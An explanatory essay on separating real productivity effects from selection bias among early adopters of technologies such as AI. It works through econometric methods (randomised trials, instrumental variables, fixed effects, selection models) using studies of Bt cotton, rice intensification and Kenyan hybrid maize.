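# Separating AI's true productivity effects from selection bias among early adopters

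## Why comparing adopters with non-adopters misleads

Selection bias is the part of the gap between adopters and non-adopters of a new technology that would exist even without the technology. An adopter is a person, farm or firm that uses it, but researchers define adopters differently. Some may count anybody with a licence, others only people who use a tool every week, so a finding about adopters means little unless the reader knows who was counted. The problem is much older than artificial intelligence, and economists worked out most of the remedies in studies of seeds, schooling and job training. It matters a lot for AI because workers and firms often decide for themselves whether to use it, and early adopters differ from those who wait.

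Suppose a company finds that its programmers who use an AI assistant finish more work than those who don't. Some of the difference may come from the assistant. But programmers who like new tools and have time to experiment with them may well have finished more work before the assistant arrived. The company's records combine the two effects, and a manager deciding whether to buy licences for everybody needs to know how much is due to the assistant. Evidence about harm has the same weakness. If careful drivers are the ones who buy cars with driver assistance, a low crash rate among those cars is weak evidence that the assistance prevents crashes.

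### The raw gap and its two parts

Measuring what a technology did for an adopter requires knowing what would have happened to the same adopter without it, which economists call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, since a person either used the technology that year or did not. *Answering Causal Questions Using Observational Data* (2021), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, illustrates the difficulty with schooling. Among American men born in the 1930s, each extra year of school was associated with about 7 percent higher earnings. But able people may both stay in school longer and earn more, which could in principle explain the whole 7 percent.

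The algebra is short. Let Y₁ be what a person would produce with the technology and Y₀ what the same person would produce without it. For adopters we see Y₁, and for non-adopters Y₀. Subtract the one average from the other, then add and subtract the adopters' average Y₀, the number nobody sees:

raw gap = (average Y₁ of adopters − average Y₀ of adopters) + (average Y₀ of adopters − average Y₀ of non-adopters)

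The first bracket is the average effect on adopters, known as the average treatment effect on the treated. The second is the selection bias, which is how much the two groups' average outcomes would have differed if neither had the technology.

This example uses invented figures for two equally large groups of workers, one of which has adopted AI, and assumes we can observe everything about them.

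| | Output without AI | Output with AI | Effect of AI | Output a researcher sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 120 | 132 | 12 | 132 |
| Non-adopters | 100 | 105 | 5 | 100 |

The raw gap between adopters and non-adopters is 132 − 100 = 32. Adopters would have produced 120 without AI, so the effect on them is 132 − 120 = 12 and the selection bias is 120 − 100 = 20. An analyst who mistook the raw gap for the effect would conclude that AI makes people 32 percent more productive, when it made these adopters 10 percent more productive and would do less for everyone else.

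A researcher sees only the last column. That column would look the same if the adopters' counterfactual were 132 instead of 120, but AI would then have had no effect. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases. Yang (2026), in a set of university lecture slides titled *Selection Bias and Randomized Controlled Trial*, gives the general rule that what one can learn about an effect depends on the assumptions behind the comparison, and that no estimation method can make up for missing assumptions.

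The usual first response is to compare adopters with non-adopters of the same age, occupation and experience. This removes the part of the bias that those traits explain. If experience explained half of the 20 points of bias above, the adjusted gap would fall to 22 points, still nearly double the true effect on adopters. The rest of the bias would come from traits that seldom appear in datasets. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences lists ability, motivation and willingness to work hard among them. One would also expect people with these traits to try new tools early.

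### Which way the bias runs

Selection bias probably often exaggerates a technology's benefits, but not always. Yang notes that comparing ChatGPT users with non-users could not rule out that the more productive workers had simply chosen to use it.

But people also adopt new tools because things are going badly. Imagine a firm that is losing customers and buys an AI system as a last resort. It would produce 80 without AI and produces 92 with it, while its healthier competitors produce 100 without AI. AI has raised the firm's output by 12, the same gain as before, yet the firm trails the non-adopters by 8 because the selection bias is now −20. A newspaper could accurately report that firms with AI do worse.

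Newborn care is a real example of this problem. Hospitals typically give extra treatment to newborns who weigh less than 1,500 grams. Lighter babies are also more likely to die, so comparing all babies above and below that cutoff would make the extra care look dangerous. In work described by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Almond, Doyle and colleagues compared only babies just under the cutoff with babies just over it, who are much alike except in treatment. Those just under it, with the extra care, died less often in their first year.

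Both kinds of selection can occur in one dataset, since keen firms and desperate ones may adopt in the same year, and the resulting biases may partly cancel. Reducing the raw gap between adopters and non-adopters is therefore not a safe correction. Researchers have to establish the direction of the bias in each case from who adopted and why.

### Why "the effect of AI" is several numbers

In the first example, AI gives adopters 12 more units and would give non-adopters 5. The average effect is the mean effect if everyone in a population adopted, so it depends on each group's share of the population. Adopters are half the workforce here, so the average effect is (12 + 5) / 2 = 8.5. If they were a tenth, it would be 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.7.

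Economists call it selection on gains when the people who expect to benefit most are the ones who adopt. This differs from selection bias, and either can occur without the other. If both groups had produced 100 without AI, there would be no selection bias, and the raw gap of 12 would be exactly the effect on adopters. With selection on gains, though, that gap would still be a poor guide to what happens when the company makes everybody use the tool.

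The relevant number depends on the decision. A firm asking whether the tool is worth its price for current users needs the effect on those users, 12. A firm about to extend the tool to non-users needs the effect on them, 5, and a forecaster estimating what universal use would do to output needs the average effect, 8.5. Selection on gains also means that the effect on adopters tends to fall as a technology spreads, even if the technology stays equally good, because each new wave of users has less to gain. An early study that finds a large effect and a later study that finds a small one may therefore both be right.

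Agricultural economists met these problems in studies of hybrid corn and family farms. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reported that hybrids, grown from crosses between specially bred lines, yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than older varieties nearly everywhere in the United States. The same percentage is worth more bushels on good land, and it was in the good corn areas that seed companies first sold hybrids and farmers switched fastest. So the early adopters had the most to gain and had been doing better to begin with. Griliches found it very hard to tell whether an area was slow to adopt because it had "poor corn" or "poor people", as the two went together so closely. Yair Mundlak found a different problem in Israeli cooperative villages, where every farm in a village had started with the same land, water and equipment. *Plowing Through the Data* recalls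 that the farms became unequal anyway. *An Economic Analysis of Established Family Farms in Israel* (Mundlak, 1964) estimated that the most efficient of 66 such farms got 58 percent more output than the least efficient from the same resources. Mundlak attributed the difference to management, which no survey had measured. The better managers also used more labour and raw materials, so anyone comparing farms would have credited feed and labour with some of the effect of the farmer's skill.

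The same difficulty arises with AI as with the feed. Later researchers have addressed it in several ways. Tavneet Suri, for example, jointly modelled Kenyan farmers' harvests and their decisions to plant hybrid maize. The most direct way is to assign adoption rather than let people choose it.

### Access by lottery

In a randomised trial, people are assigned at random to get the technology or not. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike on average in ability, motivation and everything else, measured or not. The selection bias is then zero, and the difference in average productivity between the groups is the technology's average effect on the people in the trial.

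That holds only if everyone follows their random assignment, which rarely happens outside some drug trials. An employer can offer an AI tool but can hardly make people use it, and employees who were not offered it may have an account at home. Some experiments are out of the question. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that measuring the value of finishing high school this way would require researchers to forbid some students to finish.

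Suppose a company holds a lottery for invitations to an AI tool. Of the people invited, 40 percent use it, and of the others, 10 percent use it anyway. The invited people produce 3 units more on average than the others. This difference is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being offered or assigned the technology, whether or not one uses it. It is free of selection bias because the invitations were random. It is also the average gain per person the company should expect from inviting more people of the same kind.

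The intention-to-treat estimate averages a tool's effect over everyone invited to use it, including the majority who never did, so it doesn't measure what the tool does for someone who uses it. This is most dangerous when the tool is harmful. If a tool reduced each user's productivity by 10 units and a lottery moved only 30 people in 100 to use it, the average loss per invited person would be 3 units. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a warning from the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins that intention-to-treat analyses may make unsafe treatments appear safe and effective ones useless.

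Simply comparing users with non-users among the invited would bring the selection bias straight back, since people chose whether to accept. But the lottery can do more. Take 100 invited people and 100 others. The invited group produces 300 units more in total and contains 40 users against 10, so 30 more. If the invitation changed output only by getting people to use the tool, those 30 extra users must account for all 300 units, which comes to 10 each:

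effect on those moved by the lottery = 3 / (0.40 − 0.10) = 10

The reasoning divides people into three groups that nobody can tell apart by looking. Out of every hundred people, ten would use the tool with or without an invitation, sixty wouldn't use it either way, and thirty would use it only if invited. The lottery doesn't change whether the first seventy use the tool, so they add nothing to the difference between the invited and the uninvited. The estimate of 10 is the average effect among the remaining thirty.

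Economists call the lottery an instrument, something that affects the outcome only by shifting adoption. It reveals the local average treatment effect, or LATE, which is the average effect among those whose adoption the instrument changed. In *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (1994), Imbens and Angrist proved that the division gives this number under mild conditions, even when the effect differs from person to person in ways nobody can model. They shared the 2021 Nobel prize in economics with David Card, who had done much to make such "natural experiments" common in labour economics.

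Two of the conditions are easy to check. The instrument has to be as good as random, which a lottery is by design, and it has to change how many people use the technology.

The exclusion restriction, the assumption that an instrument affects the outcome only through adoption, is harder to secure, and a lottery does not guarantee it. Suppose the invitation came with a day of training that made each invited person 1 unit more productive whether or not they opened the tool. Then the tool itself accounts for only 2 of the 3 units, and its true effect on the people the lottery moved is 2 / 0.30, or about 6.7. The formula would still return 10. Dividing by the share of people the lottery moved magnifies any direct effect of the invitation, and the smaller that share, the larger the error. Imbens and Angrist stress that nobody can test this condition from the data, so researchers have to defend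 it case by case.

The last condition is that the instrument pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. Anyone who would use the tool uninvited must also use it when invited. This is plausible in a lottery, though some people might drop a tool because their boss recommends it. The condition fails more easily in other settings. Imbens and Angrist give the example of two officials who screen applicants for a social programme, one more lenient than the other. Even if chance decides which official an applicant gets, the condition fails unless the lenient official would accept everyone the strict one would. Otherwise, some applicants would gain a place by getting the lenient official and others would lose one. The effects on these two groups can cancel, so the measured difference can be zero even if the programme helps everyone who takes part.

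Even when all of this holds, the 10 applies only to a particular thirty people in a hundred. It does not measure the effect on the ten who used the tool uninvited, who are the early adopters and may gain much more or less. Angrist had met the problem in earlier work on the Vietnam-era draft, in which a lottery over birth dates decided which American men were liable for service. Most of those who served in Vietnam had volunteered and would have gone whatever their number. The lottery could therefore be used to estimate how service affected the later earnings of men who went because of their number, but it probably revealed little about the volunteers. The LATE equals the effect on adopters only when people without an invitation cannot get the technology, because then every adopter adopted because of the invitation.

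Angrist and Alan Krueger used season of birth as an instrument for schooling. American children could leave school on reaching a certain age, and those born early in the year reached it at an earlier stage of their schooling. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, men born in the last quarter of the year had about 0.15 years more schooling than those born in the first and earned about 1.4 percent more. Dividing the earnings gap by the schooling gap gives a return of roughly 9 percent for a year of school. This was surprising because the plain comparison gave 7 percent, and ability should have made that figure too high. One explanation is that the instrument affected boys who were inclined to leave as soon as the law let them. Card suggested that such pupils often leave early because their families cannot easily borrow, and that another year of school may raise their earnings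 more than it would the average pupil's. If so, 9 percent could be the return for those boys, while 7 percent describes the whole group and includes the effect of ability. Season of birth also changes the age at which a child starts school, so the exclusion restriction is open to doubt.

### Changes over time, and effects on other people

Without a lottery, researchers can compare each adopter with itself over time. Mundlak did this with the Israeli farms, using several years of records for each. If a farmer's skill stays constant, it cannot explain why that farm's output rose from one year to the next. The method is called fixed effects because it removes the influence of every trait that does not change. Bellemare, in *Yair Mundlak and the Fixed Effects Estimator*, points out that Mundlak did not invent it but found the right use for it. Mundlak (2001), in *Production and Supply*, reports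 that raising all of a farm's inputs by 1 percent went with about 1 percent more output in the plain comparison, but about 0.8 percent more once he allowed for differences between farms. He attributed the difference to management.

Bellemare and Millimet (2025), in *Retrospectives*, trace this line of work to today's difference-in-differences studies, which take the change among adopters and subtract the change over the same period in a comparison group. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the technology. Suppose that a year before AI arrived, the adopters in the first example produced 110 and the non-adopters 95. The adopters rose by 22 to 132 and the others by 5 to 100, so the method gives an effect of 17. The true effect was 12, because the adopters were already improving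 faster and would have reached 120 without AI. The estimate wrongly includes the extra 5 they would have gained anyway. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, but this doesn't prove that the trends would have stayed parallel, because people may adopt just when their prospects change. Where a technology reaches different groups at different dates, econometricians have developed special estimators to handle the added complications.

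All of these designs also assume that there are no spillovers, meaning that one person's adoption doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. If a saleswoman with an AI tool closes 5 more deals, 3 of which would have gone to a colleague without one, the gap between them widens by 8 but their employer gains only 2. If she instead teaches the colleague what she has learned from the tool, the gap shrinks even though both have gained, so the comparison understates the tool's effect. Something like the first case happened in Austria, where the government extended unemployment benefits from seven months to four years for workers over 50 in certain regions. Those workers stayed unemployed about 15 weeks longer. But the job prospects of ineligible workers in the same regions improved, according to research summarised by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, so using them as the comparison group would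 have exaggerated the effect. Randomising individuals doesn't solve this problem. Researchers have to compare whole teams, regions or markets, so that most of the spillover stays inside the unit they are comparing. Harms to outsiders are even harder to detect this way. A man who loses his savings to a scam written with AI may never have used AI himself, and in a study of users and non-users his loss would count among the non-users.

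## Rice and cotton: comparing farmers with themselves, then a randomised trial

India approved Bt cotton in 2002. The plant carries genes from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*, and makes its own insecticide against bollworms, the caterpillars that were then the most obvious problem for Indian cotton. Economists soon reported yields 30 to 40 percent higher than those of ordinary cotton. Much of the evidence came from the first two seasons, when only a few, unusual farmers had bought the expensive new seed. Stone (2010) reviews the surveys in *Field versus Farm in Warangal*. In one of them, adopters had 58 percent more land and 75 percent more in other assets than other cotton growers.

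Some adopters, meaning farmers who planted any Bt cotton, also planted ordinary cotton. Morse, Bennett and Ismael (2007), in *Isolating the 'farmer' effect as a component of the advantage*, used this to separate the effect of the farmer from that of the seed in Jalgaon, in western India. According to Stone, adopters' ordinary cotton yielded 29 to 43 percent more than non-adopters' cotton. The Bt genes can't explain that gap, because neither group's plants had them. The gap is close to a direct measurement of selection bias, but it may understate the bias, since farmers with both seeds probably planted the Bt seed in their better fields.

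### Following the same farm from year to year

Crost, Shankar and colleagues (2007), in *Bias from farmer self-selection in genetically modified crop productivity estimates*, had records of the same Indian cotton farms over time, so they could use fixed effects, as Mundlak had on Israeli farms. In its simplest form the model is:

yield of farm i in year t = Aᵢ + Tₜ + b × Bᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Aᵢ stands for everything about the farm that stays the same, such as the farmer's skill and the terrain. Tₜ covers whatever affects all farms in a given year, such as a drought. Bᵢₜ is 1 if the farm grew Bt cotton that year and 0 if it didn't, b is the effect of Bt cotton, and eᵢₜ is everything else. The researcher subtracts each farm's average over the years from its figure for each year. Aᵢ is the same every year, so it equals its own average and drops out, which means the researcher doesn't have to measure skill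 or even define it.

In an invented example, a skilled farmer harvests 700 kilograms an acre from ordinary cotton, switches to Bt the next year and harvests 850. A less skilled neighbour keeps the ordinary seed and goes from 500 to 520. In the second year, the gap between them is 330 kilograms. Comparing each farmer with himself gives a gain of 150 for the one who switched and 20 for the one who didn't. The difference, 130, is the estimate of b.

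Crost and colleagues found that efficient farmers adopted Bt cotton at a higher rate than less efficient ones. Stone quotes them as saying that self-selection would account for more than half of the apparent yield gain in the kind of comparison most earlier studies had made. The remaining gain was still significant and more than paid for the more expensive seed.

Kathage and Qaim (2012), in *Economic impacts and impact dynamics of Bt (Bacillus thuringiensis) cotton in India*, used a longer run of data, from 2002 to 2008. The survey covered 533 cotton farmers, according to an earlier discussion paper of theirs. After controlling for selection, they found that Bt cotton raised yields per acre by 24 percent and profits by 50 percent. Profit is what remains after costs, so a moderate rise in yield can produce a large rise in profit. Adopting households also spent 18 percent more on consumption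 in 2006–2008, and they found no sign that the benefits were fading.

These estimates depend on farms that changed seed. *Genetically Modified Crops and Food Security*, which covers the same survey years, counts 131 households growing Bt cotton in 2002 and 375 in 2008. This much switching helps the method. But a farm that grew only Bt cotton in every round can't be compared with itself growing other cotton. The 24 percent estimate therefore applies mainly to farmers who switched during the survey, and less to the very first adopters, who may have gained more or less.

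### Changing circumstances and the best field

Fixed effects remove only the differences between farmers that stay constant over time. A farmer who gets a loan may dig a well and buy Bt seed in the same year, and the estimated effect of the seed would then include the effect of the well. Another farmer may lose most of a crop to bollworms and buy Bt seed for the next season. If there are fewer bollworms on his land that year, his yield would have recovered even without the seed, and the estimate would again be too high.

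Farm fixed effects also don't account for the choice of field. Until some Indian states capped prices in 2006, Bt seed cost about four times as much as ordinary seed. Farmers who pay that much tend to plant it where the irrigation is best and look after it well. Stone, an anthropologist who spent 60 weeks doing fieldwork in Warangal district in southern India, saw many farmers spend extra money and attention on their Bt fields. In Jalgaon, adopters spent more on bollworm sprays for their Bt plots than for their ordinary ones, though the Bt plants needed such sprays less. Stone calls this cultivation bias. Comparing two fields on the same farm doesn't remove it, because the farmer treats them differently.

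It is hard to say how much of the 24 percent comes from extra care. But seed became much cheaper during the survey period, which gave farmers less reason to take extra care of their Bt fields. *Sustainable agriculture and GM crops* (Subramanian, 2023) reprints figures showing that seed costs fell from about 1,600 rupees an acre in 2002–2004 to about 910 in 2006–2008. If the gain had come mostly from extra care, one would expect it to shrink as seed got cheaper. Kathage and Qaim found that it held steady and may even have grown.

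Stone tried to avoid both biases by comparing whole villages before and after they adopted Bt cotton. In 2003, Bt seed made up 2 percent of cotton seed purchases in Stone's sample from four Warangal villages, and Stone excluded those buyers. By 2007 nearly everyone grew Bt cotton, so there was no longer a special group of adopters or a favoured Bt field. Yields had risen 18 percent and farmers sprayed insecticide 55 percent less often.

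The 18 percent also depends on how many records came from each village. Gudeppad, where yields were high in both years, supplied 61 percent of the yield records in 2003 but 33 percent in 2007, which pulled the 2007 average down. If each village is given its 2003 share of the records in both years, the increase is about 31 percent. Yields rose by 34 to 60 percent in three of the villages and fell by 10 percent in the most prosperous one, a drop that could be due to chance.

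A before-and-after comparison also has no group that went without Bt cotton, so it can't separate the seed's effect from the effects of everything else that changed between 2003 and 2007. Stone points out that cotton yields in the state had begun to recover four years before Bt cotton arrived, so some of the increase might have happened without it.

K. R. Kranthi and Stone later argued that Bt cotton had brought India no enduring benefit. According to a summary by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, Qaim replied that their case for 2002–2008 ignored more precise farm-level data and better methods covering the same years. Qaim has the better argument for that period, because national totals, unlike farm-level data, mix adopters with non-adopters and good regions with bad. But the farm panel ends in 2008, so it can't show what happened later.

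Subramanian surveyed 320 randomly chosen households in one southern district, Ballari, between 2012 and 2017, and found stagnant yields and no effect on profits. By then bollworms had evolved resistance to the first versions of the crop. Nobody in the sample still grew ordinary cotton, which removed the selection bias but also left no comparison group. Subramanian therefore used the share of a farm's land under Bt cotton, which measures what happens when farmers grow more cotton and less of other crops. The estimated effect of that share on yield was −602 kilograms an acre in one pair of seasons and +752 in the next, when average yields never exceeded 1,000. Such unstable estimates probably reflect good and bad years for pests more than any effect of the seed, and Subramanian says they are not causal.

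### Two ways of growing rice on one farm

A comparison within a single season was possible in Madagascar, where Henri de Laulanié, a French Jesuit priest, developed the System of Rice Intensification (SRI) in the 1980s. Farmers using SRI transplant rice seedlings when they are very young, one to a spot and far apart. They weed often and keep the soil damp rather than flooded. SRI requires no new seed or chemicals, so its results depend on how carefully the farmer works, which makes its effect unusually hard to separate from the skill of the farmers who choose it.

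Barrett, Moser and colleagues (2003), in *Better Technology, Better Plots or Better Farmers?*, surveyed 111 farmers who were growing rice by both SRI and traditional methods at the same time. Their SRI plots yielded 6.3 tonnes a hectare and their traditional plots 3.4, a gain of 88 percent. Their traditional plots already yielded over 75 percent more than the national average, so these were strong farmers or farmers in good places.

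The researchers took the difference between each farmer's two harvests and related it to differences between the two plots in land, labour, manure, soil and water:

difference in harvest = effect of the method + effect of different inputs + effect of different soil and water + everything else

The farmer's education, health and work ethic, along with the local rainfall, are the same on both sides of the subtraction, so they cancel. A common alternative is to model the decision to adopt, as Suri did in Kenya. Barrett and colleagues chose not to, partly because that method only separates adopters from non-adopters and so can't account for differences in skill among adopters.

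The researchers attributed 43 percent of the observed 88 percent gain to the method, 1 percent to better plots and 56 percent to the farmers. They concluded that SRI by itself raised output by 37 percent. The small share for plots is believable, because soil tests on some of the fields found SRI and traditional plots much alike, with slightly more phosphorus and carbon in the traditional ones.

The farmers' share is harder to interpret. Both yields behind the 88 percent came from the same people, so any skill that adds the same amount to every plot has already cancelled out. Barrett and colleagues calculated the farmers' share as what remained after subtracting their estimates for the method and the plots. That remainder could be error in the model, or it could be skill that raises yields more under SRI than under the old method. If it is skill, most of the 88 percent is a real effect on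 these adopters, and 37 percent is nearer to what a less skilled farmer could expect. But the paper's data give the skill explanation little support, because a farmer whose traditional plot yielded one kilogram more than someone else's also got about one kilogram more from SRI. This suggests that skill adds much the same under either method.

The published version, *Better Technology, Better Plots, or Better Farmers?* (Barrett, Moser and colleagues, 2004), still attributes about half of the observed gain to the farmers, but it credits the method with an increase of more than 84 percent, up from 37 percent in the working paper. The abstract doesn't explain the change. If 84 percent is about half of the total gain, the total must be around 170 percent, roughly twice the working paper's 88 percent. The revision therefore seems to have changed the size of the overall gain, or how the researchers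 expressed it, rather than the split between farmer and method. Either way, one research project produced two estimates of the same effect that differ by a factor of more than two, which suggests that the answer depends heavily on modelling choices.

Both versions leave out farmers who had stopped using SRI, because the 2003 sample contains only current users. In an earlier survey by Christine Moser and Christopher Barrett, 40 percent of the Malagasy farmers who had tried SRI had since dropped it. The researchers behind the 2003 sample also picked villages where SRI had done relatively well, and they expected these choices to inflate the estimated gain. Even in this sample, more than a third of farmers harvested less rice per day of work under SRI than under the old method. SRI harvests also varied more, and the researchers calculated that a farmer with ordinary attitudes to risk would probably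 not choose SRI.

### Random training in Bangladesh

Rice scientists remained sceptical and kept asking for an experiment on ordinary farmers' fields. Barrett, Islam and colleagues ran one in Bangladesh with BRAC, a large development organisation, and reported it in *Experimental Evidence on Adoption and Impact of the System of Rice Intensification* (2021). The experiment covered 5,486 farmers in 182 villages where nobody had used the system before. The researchers chose 120 villages at random for training and kept the other 62 as controls. In each training village they invited between 10 and 30 farmers, also chosen at random. A year later they repeated the training in a random half of the 120 villages.

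The training lasted a day and included a video and a question session. Each farmer got lunch and about four dollars, slightly more than a day's wage, and only four of those invited refused. Field staff visited the plots during the season and counted a farmer as an adopter if they saw at least three of six recommended practices on at least one of his plots, so "adoption" could mean a modest change.

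| Farmers | Used SRI in year 1 | Used SRI in year 2 | Year 1 users who had stopped by year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in both years | 49% | 53% | 22% |
| Trained in year 1 only | 50% | 38% | 47% |
| Untrained, in villages with two rounds of training | 7–8% | 12% | 64% |
| Untrained, in villages with one round | 7–8% | 9% | 53% |
| Control villages | 0% | 0% | – |

Training clearly got people to try SRI, and a second round kept them using it. Some of their neighbours copied them. Most adopters were only experimenting, though. In the second year, farmers with two rounds of training used SRI on about 26 percent of their land, and hardly any farmed all of it that way.

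By the end of the second year, yields were 14 to 17 percent higher in the training villages than in the control villages. Costs per unit of land were 13 to 16 percent higher, mainly because SRI needs more family labour, irrigation and organic fertiliser. Profits were 21 to 34 percent higher. Because training was assigned at random, selection bias cannot explain these differences. They are intention-to-treat effects, meaning the effects of offering training, whether or not farmers took up SRI.

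Barrett and colleagues used the training as an instrument to estimate the effect of SRI itself. They found that SRI raised yields by 24 percent and profits by 47 percent among farmers whose adoption the training changed (the local average treatment effect).

This works only if training raised yields solely by getting farmers to adopt SRI, and the results strongly suggest that it didn't. Final adoption ranged from 9 percent in one group of untrained neighbours to 53 percent among farmers with two rounds of training. If the gains came only through adoption, the second group should have gained about six times as much as the first, but the gains of the four groups were statistically indistinguishable. Dividing each group's yield gain by its adoption rate gives 33 percent per adopter among the farmers with two rounds of training and an implausible-looking 148 percent among the neighbours.

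Barrett and colleagues suggest that selection on gains accounts for some of this. Farmers who take up a method after only hearing about it from neighbours may be those best able to profit from it, while heavier training draws in farmers with less to gain, so the gain per adopter would fall as training increases. Selection on gains doesn't explain why farmers who never adopted also did better. When the researchers let training have an effect separate from adoption, training's effect stayed almost as large as before and adoption added almost nothing.

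This second check is weaker than it looks, because it compares farmers who chose SRI with farmers who didn't. Before the trial, the farmers who never adopted SRI had made higher profits from rice than those who adopted it and kept using it, so the check could miss a real gain from SRI. In Madagascar the bias had run the other way, with the better farmers adopting. The comparison across the four groups avoids selection bias because the groups were random, and it supports the same conclusion.

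The researchers found no sign that the training had changed local wages or raised rice prices, the obvious ways it could have affected farmers who didn't adopt SRI. Their preferred guess is that it taught those farmers useful things besides SRI. A farmer might learn that his field drains too badly for the new method and still manage his water better afterwards. Some agronomists have long argued that SRI is mostly good farming under a new name, and earlier trials in Bangladesh had found that the best existing practices did better than SRI. The cutoff for adoption may matter, since a farmer who picked up two of the six practices counted as a non-adopter, though other measures of adoption gave similar results. The farmers also knew and trusted BRAC, and any who hoped for other favours from it may have tried harder or reported better harvests in later surveys. The researchers cannot test their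 own explanation and call the result a puzzle.

The first section imagined a lottery for an AI tool in which the invitation came with a useful day of training. Roughly the same thing happened here, and in Bangladesh the training's side effect may account for most of the measured effect.

In the training villages, SRI adopters and non-adopters had statistically indistinguishable yields, so a researcher who surveyed only those villages would have concluded that SRI does nothing. But the trial had randomly assigned whole villages to training or control, and comparing the training villages with the control villages revealed a yield gain that adopters and non-adopters shared.

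Barrett and colleagues say that their trial confirms the many observational findings of gains from SRI. It does support the belief that promoting SRI raises yields and profits, which is the important result for an aid agency, because an agency can offer training but can't make anyone adopt. It gives much weaker support to claims about the method itself. The 24 percent gain for adopters is a little below the gains of 30 percent or more in much of the observational literature, and far below the 84 percent from Madagascar, and even it probably includes the effects of whatever else the training taught. The trial also contradicted observational studies that had found that households gained little overall because they moved labour from other jobs into rice. In Bangladesh, farmers in the training villages tended to report better savings, food security and satisfaction with life.

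### Which seed, and how much effort

Field staff in Bangladesh could see how far apart farmers had planted their seedlings. Seed varieties are harder to check, and most surveys rely on what farmers say they planted. In Warangal, some farmers told Stone they weren't sure whether they had bought Bt seed.

*Estimating the Productivity Impacts of Technology Adoption in the Presence of Misclassification* compares farmers' reports of what they grew with DNA tests of the crop. It finds 25 percent false negatives (farmers who grew an improved variety without saying so) and 10 percent false positives (farmers who said they grew one but didn't).

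Such errors can hide a large part of the effect. Suppose 100 farmers grow the improved seed and harvest 120 each, and 100 don't and harvest 100 each. If 25 of the growers say they don't grow it and 10 of the others say they do, the 85 who report growing it average 117.6 and the other 115 average 104.3. The measured gap is 13.3 instead of 20, so a third of the effect is lost even without selection bias. Fixed effects can make this worse because they rely on changes in what a farmer grows, and some of the recorded changes will only reflect a mistake made in one year and not the next.

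With an instrument, misreporting inflates the estimated effect instead of shrinking it. The first section's lottery raised use of a tool by 30 percentage points and output by 3 units, so the effect on people who used the tool because of the lottery was 3 / 0.30, or 10 units. With the same rates of misreporting, 75 percent of users would report correctly and 10 percent of non-users would wrongly report use. The measured rise in use would then be only 75 − 10 = 65 percent of the true 30 points, or 19.5 points, and the estimated effect would be 3 / 0.195, or about 15 units. This assumes that people make mistakes at random. If more skilled farmers also know their seed better, the bias can go in either direction.

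Even a trial with perfect records may not isolate the seed's effect, because farmers who know they have a new seed treat it differently. This is the cultivation bias of the Bt cotton studies, and randomising who gets the seed doesn't prevent it. *Behavioral Responses and the Impact of New Agricultural Technologies* (Bulte, Beekman and colleagues, 2014) measured the size of this bias in Tanzania with two trials that randomly assigned farmers a modern or a traditional variety of cowpea. In the first trial, farmers knew which variety they had. The second was double-blind, so neither the farmers nor the people handing out the seed knew who had which variety.

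In the ordinary trial, the difference between the two groups combines the seed's advantage with any extra effort farmers put into growing it. In the blind trial, farmers with either seed have the same beliefs about what they are growing, so they have no reason to put more effort into the modern one. Bulte and colleagues found that farmers' effort explained the entire effect measured in the ordinary trial.

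A government that hands out clearly labelled seed will get the extra effort too, so it makes sense for the ordinary trial to measure the effects of seed and effort together. But if a farmer moves the new seed onto his best land and weeds it more often, something else on the farm gets worse land and less weeding, so the trial can show a gain where the farm as a whole has gained little or nothing. Blinding also has a drawback, because some seeds may do well only when the farmer knows what they are and changes how he plants or waters them. A blind trial also requires two versions that the user can't tell apart, so it can't be used to test SRI or an AI assistant.

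## Hybrid maize in Kenya: modelling who chooses to adopt

Comparing the same farmer's harvests over time can't measure the effect of hybrid seed on farmers who never change their seed, and Kenya has many such farmers. Hybrid maize has been on sale there since the 1960s. In research station trials, hybrid seed and fertiliser raised yields by 40 to 100 percent. Yet about a third of maize-growing households still planted non-hybrid seed in 1997, and 40 percent did in 2004. In the United States, nearly every farmer had switched to hybrids decades earlier.

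*Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* (Suri, 2009; final version in *Econometrica*, 2011) suggests that Kenyan farmers who don't grow hybrid maize may have good reasons. Hybrid maize may bring a large gain on average but little to many farmers, or it may cost too much to obtain where they live. Testing this requires estimating what hybrid maize would do for farmers who don't grow it, so Suri used a selection model, which estimates the adoption decision together with the outcome.

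The data came from a survey of 1,202 households that Kenya's Tegemeo Institute ran with Michigan State University. Suri relied mainly on the 1997 and 2004 rounds and counted a household as an adopter in any season when it planted hybrid maize. Hybrid seed loses most of its advantage when farmers replant seed saved from their harvest, so they have to buy it again every year and can easily stop. Only 2 percent of households planted both hybrid and non-hybrid maize in the same season, so Suri could not compare two plots on the same farm, the method researchers had used for rice in Madagascar.

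The usual methods gave very different estimates of the yield gain from hybrid maize. Comparing hybrid growers with other farmers in the same province who used similar inputs gave a gain of 54 percent. Farm fixed effects gave between 2 and 9 percent. Using distance to the nearest fertiliser seller as an instrument for planting hybrid gave 277 percent. Suri measured yields in logarithms and read a coefficient of 0.54 as 54 percent, but the exact conversion is 72 percent, and a coefficient of 2.77 means a harvest sixteen times as large. If gains vary between farms, some disagreement is natural, because fixed effects rely on households that changed seed and the instrument relies on households whose choice of seed depends on the distance to a seller.

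### Heckman's correction

The best-known selection correction, published by the economist James Heckman in 1979, treats a person's choice as evidence about things nobody measured. If two households both plant hybrid maize, but one is next door to a seed shop and the other is 20 kilometres away, the distant one probably had a strong reason to make the trip, such as unusual skill or land that suits the crop.

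The researcher first models each household's choice of seed. Household i plants hybrid maize if cᵢ + uᵢ is above zero, where cᵢ combines the measured factors that affect the choice, such as land, family size and distance to a shop, and uᵢ combines the unmeasured ones. If uᵢ follows a bell curve, the researcher can use the records of who planted what to estimate cᵢ for every household, and with it the probability of planting hybrid.

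Next comes the correction term, which is the average unmeasured push among households that had the same cᵢ and made the same choice:

correction for adopters = f(c) / F(c)

correction for non-adopters = −f(c) / (1 − F(c))

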